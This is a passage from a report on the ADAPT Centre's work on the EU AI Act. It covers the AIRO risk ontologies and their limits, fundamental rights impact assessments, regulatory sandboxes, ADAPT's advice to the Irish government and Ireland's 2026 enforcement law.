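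IBM Research used AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, a system for managing AI risks, and in later work. This is good evidence that people outside ADAPT can build on AIRO. It doesn't show that a provider could use AIRO to prepare its compliance documents, because IBM's researchers were developing risk tools, not reporting on a product's technical file.

The group also brought AIRO and VAIR into the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a W3C community group had started for data protection law. The community group agreed to widen its scope, created new extensions for AI and the AI Act, and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk. A provider like AIEduX, which has duties under both data protection law and the AI Act because it processes video of students, could use one vocabulary for both.

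The community group's members had to accept each concept, which gave the ontologies an additional review. The review wasn't fully independent, since Pandit and Golpayegani are both DPV authors. Golpayegani and colleagues found only two studies that reuse AIRO through DPV. One is an ontology for fundamental rights impact assessments, which Pandit co-wrote, and the other is Eticas's risk taxonomy for AI audits.

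### What a well-formed record can't show

Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the ontologies on a few illustrative examples and did not apply them in a real-world setting. Besides Proctify, they modelled Uber's identity check and the Spanish police's VioGén from public information. They also ran automated checks for logical contradictions and common design faults in the ontologies, and fixed or explained the problems they found. These checks do not test whether the information a provider records with the ontologies is true.

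Two correctly formatted statements in the Proctify record are examples of this problem. One lists "facial recognition" as a capability, although the software's description mentions analysing students' behaviour but not identifying them. The other states that Proctify complies with the EU's data protection regulation but includes no evidence.

In a conformity assessment, someone would need to know how often Proctify wrongly flags students with darker skin, whether the tests included enough of these students, and whether any remaining gap in error rates is acceptable. A record can include the test results or refer to them, but someone still has to judge whether the tests were good enough. For an education system like Proctify, that would be the provider itself.

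Queries also can't find a risk that nobody has recorded. If AIEduX had never tested Proctify on students with disabilities, its record might have listed one fewer risk, and the software could not have detected the omission.

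## Fundamental rights, enforcement and ADAPT's advice to Ireland

The EU developed its product safety system for goods such as toys and lifts, whose dangers inspectors can usually test for. The AI Act uses the same system to protect fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and the right to education, but violations of these rights are much harder to test for. ADAPT's researchers expect regulators to learn how to do this largely through practice, and they have advised the Irish government on how to organise that learning.

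*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to two changes. Earlier laws in this system protected health and safety, and each covered one class of product. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights and covers AI in every sector. Authorities therefore have to enforce unfamiliar protections in many fields at once.

### When people can rely on the Charter

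The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's own institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. To use it against a private employer or bank, a person needs an article with "direct effect", meaning that a court can apply it without any further legislation. The wording must be clear, precise and unconditional. By Lewis and colleagues' count, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on this for only four Charter provisions:

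| Charter provision | Right | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 21 | Non-discrimination | Yes |
| Article 31(2) | Limits on working hours, rest periods and annual leave | Yes |
| Article 47 | Effective remedy and fair trial | Yes |
| Article 27 | Workers' information and consultation | No |

If a private company started ranking its warehouse staff with AI without consulting them, the staff couldn't win a case on Article 27 of the Charter alone. They would need a more specific law, and Lewis and colleagues point out that many exist, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's equality directives. The GDPR binds companies directly, but directives generally don't, so workers have to rely on the national laws that implement them. A gap in those laws can leave a right without a practical remedy.

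ADAPT made a bolder claim in its July 2024 submission to the Irish government, which appears in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. It suggested that the AI Act might override Charter rights that lack direct effect, such as freedom of expression. This seems wrong, because the Charter has the same rank as the EU treaties, so courts must interpret the Act in line with it and can strike down conflicting provisions. The 2025 paper argues only that the lack of direct effect may hinder enforcement against private parties.

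### What product safety law adds

Under the product safety approach, a private provider has to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights before it sells a high-risk system, whether or not anyone goes to court. This includes risks to rights that nobody could enforce against it under the Charter. In the warehouse example, the Act directly requires the employer to inform the workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, though this is less than consulting them.

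Authorities can also get information that individuals can't. A rejected job applicant rarely knows how the software treated other applicants, but a market surveillance authority can demand the test results. Under Article 82, it can even order changes to a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still puts people's rights at risk. ADAPT recognises this advantage in its submission, noting that issues companies used to handle through voluntary ethics codes now come with legally binding accountability.

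The weakness is that engineers can agree on a safe load for a lift, but there is no equivalent limit for risks to rights. Lewis and colleagues also note that the people affected have little formal role. They can complain to an authority, ask for an explanation of some decisions, and get protection as whistleblowers. The Act gives them no right to compensation, so it works better alongside equality and data protection law than as a replacement for it.

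### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Harmonised standards will settle much of the technical detail, so it matters who drafts them. Lewis and colleagues worry that large multinationals dominate the drafting because they can afford to keep experts on the committees for years. Charities, academics and small companies struggle to do the same. The companies that the Act regulates could therefore have the most say over how to comply with it.

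They also feared that adopting international standards, which experts from all over the world write, would further dilute weaker European voices. This is less of a concern now that CEN and CENELEC are writing their own texts on quality and risk management. A remaining problem is that the standards bodies' rules keep legal compliance out of the main text of a standard to avoid creating trade barriers. An annex links the standard's clauses to the law instead. Fundamental rights and ethics tend to end up in technical reports, which contain no requirements.

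Public access to standards is also disputed. Standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling standards, but people may need to read a harmonised standard to know what the law requires. In case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, responded with a legal challenge, so in 2025 Lewis and colleagues considered the funding model's future uncertain.

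General AI standards also have to work alongside standards for particular products. The maker of an AI medical device might have to follow both, and their terms or controls may conflict because separate committees wrote them at different times. A joint committee could fix this, but two groups of voters would have to agree, which usually takes longer.

This is not a good reason to exclude industry from writing standards. Lewis and colleagues accept that practitioners help to make standards technically correct and usable. The problem is that fewer participants know what it is like to be affected by the system.

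### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. ADAPT's submission overstates this duty by describing it as mandatory for most deployers of such systems. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software doesn't need to do an FRIA.

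A public university that wanted to use Proctify would need a fundamental rights impact assessment. The university would have to describe how and how often it planned to use the software, which students might be affected, the specific risks of harm, and who would supervise the system. It would also have to explain what it would do if the harm occurred, including how students could complain. It would then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

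Most established impact assessments deal with one right or a few related ones, such as data protection or equality, whereas a FRIA potentially covers all fundamental rights. In its submission, ADAPT counts 17 rights in the Act's Recital 48, which correspond to 23 articles of the Charter, and suggests that the Act could affect all 50 of the Charter's substantive articles. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) also argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that the effects of AI extend beyond those 23 articles.

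Marta Lasek-Markey, a postdoctoral researcher at ADAPT, and Linda Hogan, a professor of ecumenics at Trinity, examine FRIAs in terms of vulnerability and intersectionality. Intersectionality is the idea that several characteristics can combine to put someone at a particular disadvantage. With Proctify, for example, the error rate might look tolerable for students with darker skin and for students with a disability, but be much worse for students in both groups. An assessment that considered each group separately would miss this. Testing every combination is difficult because some groups will contain very few students, so the university may also have to ask students about their experiences.

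ADAPT's submission proposes a procedure in three steps, modelled on the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR already requires:

1. Decide whether the organisation needs a FRIA, based on whether the system is high-risk.
2. Identify the rights at stake, assess the level of risk and whether it is acceptable, and weigh the risks against each other and against the system's expected benefits.
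3. Decide what to do: abandon the use, consult lawyers and affected people about further measures, or set requirements for building or buying the system.

The first step should also include identifying what kind of deployer the organisation is, because Article 27 applies only to some deployers. The third step is particularly useful because Article 27 doesn't specify which findings should stop a deployment. Weighing risks against benefits needs care, since the Charter allows only proportionate limits on rights and protects the essence of each right whatever the benefits.

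The FRIA ontology that Pandit co-wrote builds on the Data Privacy Vocabulary and uses the same similarity between the two assessments. A university that had already assessed Proctify under the GDPR would have much of the information about Proctify's purpose, its data and the students involved. The university would still need to assess the effects on rights such as education, which a data protection assessment might barely mention.

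Ireland could also require more of its public bodies than the Act does. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before they deploy it. The duties on providers are fully harmonised, which leaves little room for a country to add more.

### A map of regulatory learning

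Lewis and colleagues use "regulatory learning" for the ways in which regulators, companies and affected people find out how the law works and adjust to it. They arrange these activities along three axes:

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Type of AI system | Includes prohibited, high-risk and general-purpose AI, and systems with only transparency duties |
| Protection | Health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment |
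| Learning activity | Learning by individuals, learning within organisations, learning through enforcement, and "meta-learning", which uses the results to change rules or guidance |

They also divide the participants into three classes. Value-chain actors include providers, deployers and their suppliers. Oversight authorities include regulators and standards bodies. Affected stakeholders are the people the Act is meant to protect and the groups that represent them.

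One important source of lessons is the regulatory sandbox. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* describes it as a controlled setting in which a provider can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. ADAPT's submission suggests one on how public bodies buy AI for higher education, with universities, software companies and student unions taking part. Suppose a company brought in software that predicts which students will drop out, a use that Annex III doesn't clearly cover. A lesson from the trial could change the law as follows:

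1. The company tests the software and records how accurate it is for different groups of students.
2. The supervising authority finds that staff have begun to steer students with high scores towards easier courses. Student unions help explain the effects, and the authority describes the problem in its report on the trial.
3. The authority includes the lesson in its annual report to the Commission's AI Office and the European AI Board, where national representatives meet.
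4. The Commission considers it in the yearly review of Annex III. It can add the use if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the Council can object.
5. Providers of similar software reclassify their products. ADAPT would have to add the new purpose to VAIR and write a rule for it.

The lesson could easily get lost between the third and fourth steps. One trial involves one product and perhaps a few universities, so the Commission would want to know whether other countries had seen the same thing. It would struggle to find out if their authorities described the problem in different words or published nothing.

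This is the best argument for Lewis and colleagues' proposal to share findings as open data. They recommend that authorities use common, machine-readable formats, publish as much as they can, and put confidential findings in "data spaces" with controlled access. They cite as precedents the EU's open data portal, which combines datasets from national portals, and its ontology for public procurement. These show that public bodies can agree on a shared vocabulary, but companies in a sandbox may not want their failures made public, and governments publish tenders because they want companies to find them.

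In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), Deirdre Ahern, a Trinity law professor who contributed to ADAPT's submission, questions whether sandboxes will attract enough providers. Providers worry about confidentiality, the authority can't relax the law for them during the trial, and taking part doesn't earn the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Under the Act, however, authorities can't fine participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

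Spain has the most useful experience so far. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used that experience to write compliance guidelines, published that December. Lessons from a sandbox can therefore inform guidance within about a year, though changing the Act itself will probably take longer.

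The map is less helpful for deciding what to do first. Lewis and colleagues list 23 meta-learning activities, from drafting standards to revising the Act, and mark which of 14 other activities are likely to inform them or be affected by them. All seven enforcement activities inform the revision of Annexes I and III. Nearly every other pair of activities is linked too, which supports their case for sharing information but gives an authority with a small budget little guidance on where to spend it.

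### What ADAPT advised

ADAPT submitted its advice to the Irish enterprise department on 16 July 2024, according to the ADAPT Centre (2025). Nine people contributed, including Lewis, Lasek-Markey, Pandit, Golpayegani and Ahern. Their main recommendations were:

- Regulators: consider a single AI authority, which could concentrate expertise and give companies one place to go. The alternative would be a formal forum for cooperation between regulators.
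- Rights: work out which EU and Irish laws already give people enforceable rights in the areas the Act covers, together with the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. Start with employment, social security, life and health insurance, and asylum and visas. Ask the EU what the Act is meant to do for rights that no other law protects, and how to resolve conflicts between rights.
- Communication: put all guidance on one searchable portal and keep a schedule of forthcoming rules and consultations. Let existing advisory bodies, such as the AI Advisory Council, oversee this.
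- Sandboxes: run several, opening and closing them as needs change, and avoid repeating trials from other countries.
- Incidents: develop templates and a shared classification for reports of serious incidents, borrowing from cybersecurity.
- Impact assessments: align FRIAs with data protection assessments to avoid duplicate work, and press for one format across the EU.
- Data sharing: use the EU's Data Governance Act to share test data and methods, possibly through new non-profit bodies.
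- Contracts: adapt the EU's model terms between AI providers and their suppliers for companies used to common law, especially North American ones.

The submission also recommends focusing early learning on public procurement. This is sensible because public bodies have a direct duty to protect rights and can usually publish more about what they buy than private companies can. A good public contract could also lead the supplier to adopt better practice with its other customers.

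The advice is strong on coordination but includes little about cost. Several sandboxes, a portal and a legal mapping exercise would need staff, and the submission includes no estimate of how many. It ranks the areas for legal mapping, which would at least help a small team get started.

Other respondents also wanted some central coordination. SIPTU, Ireland's largest trade union, favoured a single authority with divisions for different sectors and an oversight board that included unions and employers. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland suggested one market surveillance authority that would consult sector regulators. Scale Ireland, which represents technology start-ups, proposed a central authority to support the existing regulators, which would handle enforcement. ADAPT paid much more attention than these three to how the Act relates to Charter rights, but SIPTU had a clearer plan than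 ADAPT for giving affected people a permanent say, through seats on the board.

ADAPT returned to sandboxes in January 2026 with a response to the Commission's draft rules for them (ADAPT Centre, 2026). According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the draft aims to create common arrangements for how authorities set up, run and supervise all sandboxes under the Act. Similar procedures would make national trials easier to compare, which matters for the kind of learning Lewis and colleagues want.

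### What Ireland did

Ireland chose to spread enforcement across existing regulators. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) puts the number of national competent authorities at 15. President Catherine Connolly signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 on 21 July. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reports that parliament passed the bill without amendments and that its provisions take effect on dates the minister sets.

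The law also created the AI Office of Ireland, an independent body separate from the Commission's AI Office. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) names Paul Byrne, formerly of the Medical Council, as its first chief executive. The office coordinates the other authorities, gives them access to technical expertise and supports joint investigations. It was due to start work on 2 August 2026. According to Matheson, the government also intended to make the office a market surveillance authority.

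The authorities can begin with compliance notices, then ban or seize products, and finally seek fines or prosecutions, with independent adjudication and court oversight. The department planned a second law for autumn 2026, partly to bring in the EU's July amendment.

Some of these choices resemble ADAPT's advice:

| ADAPT's advice | Ireland's choice |
|---|---|
| One regulator, or formal cooperation between several | Several regulators, with an office to coordinate them |
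| One portal for guidance | One contact point for the public, the Commission and regulators |
| Several sandboxes | Legal powers to set up sandboxes |
| Shared formats for incident reports | A mechanism for reporting serious incidents |

The last two rows draw on Pinsent Masons' *Irish law for enforcing the EU AI Act set to be finalised* (2026), which described the bill before it passed without changes. None of the matches shows that ADAPT influenced the government, because the EU AI Act already requires a single contact point, at least one sandbox and incident reporting, and other respondents had also asked for central coordination. Ireland chose between one regulator and many by taking the option that ADAPT had presented as the alternative.

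Coordinating the Irish bodies involved will be hard. In 2025, Lewis and colleagues counted ten Irish agencies and departments that handled market surveillance under the Annex I product laws, and nine bodies that protected fundamental rights. They also asked how the two groups would share the work when a system might have breached someone's rights. The AI Office can bring them together, but it will need staff who understand both product testing and equality law.

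### Seats on official bodies

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) lists Ahern among the seven members of the board that oversees the AI Office's work. Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, chairs the board. Ahern had also served on the government's AI Advisory Council since 2024. Ahern brings to the board research on why companies might stay away from sandboxes.

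Abeba Birhane, an ADAPT researcher who directs Trinity's AI Accountability Lab, joined the AI Act Advisory Forum in June 2026. The forum advises the European Commission and the AI Board on carrying out the Act. Birhane is one of three members from Ireland, according to the ADAPT Centre's *Trinity College Dublin & ADAPT's Dr Abeba Birhane Elected* (2026). Birhane researches how to audit AI models and their training data.
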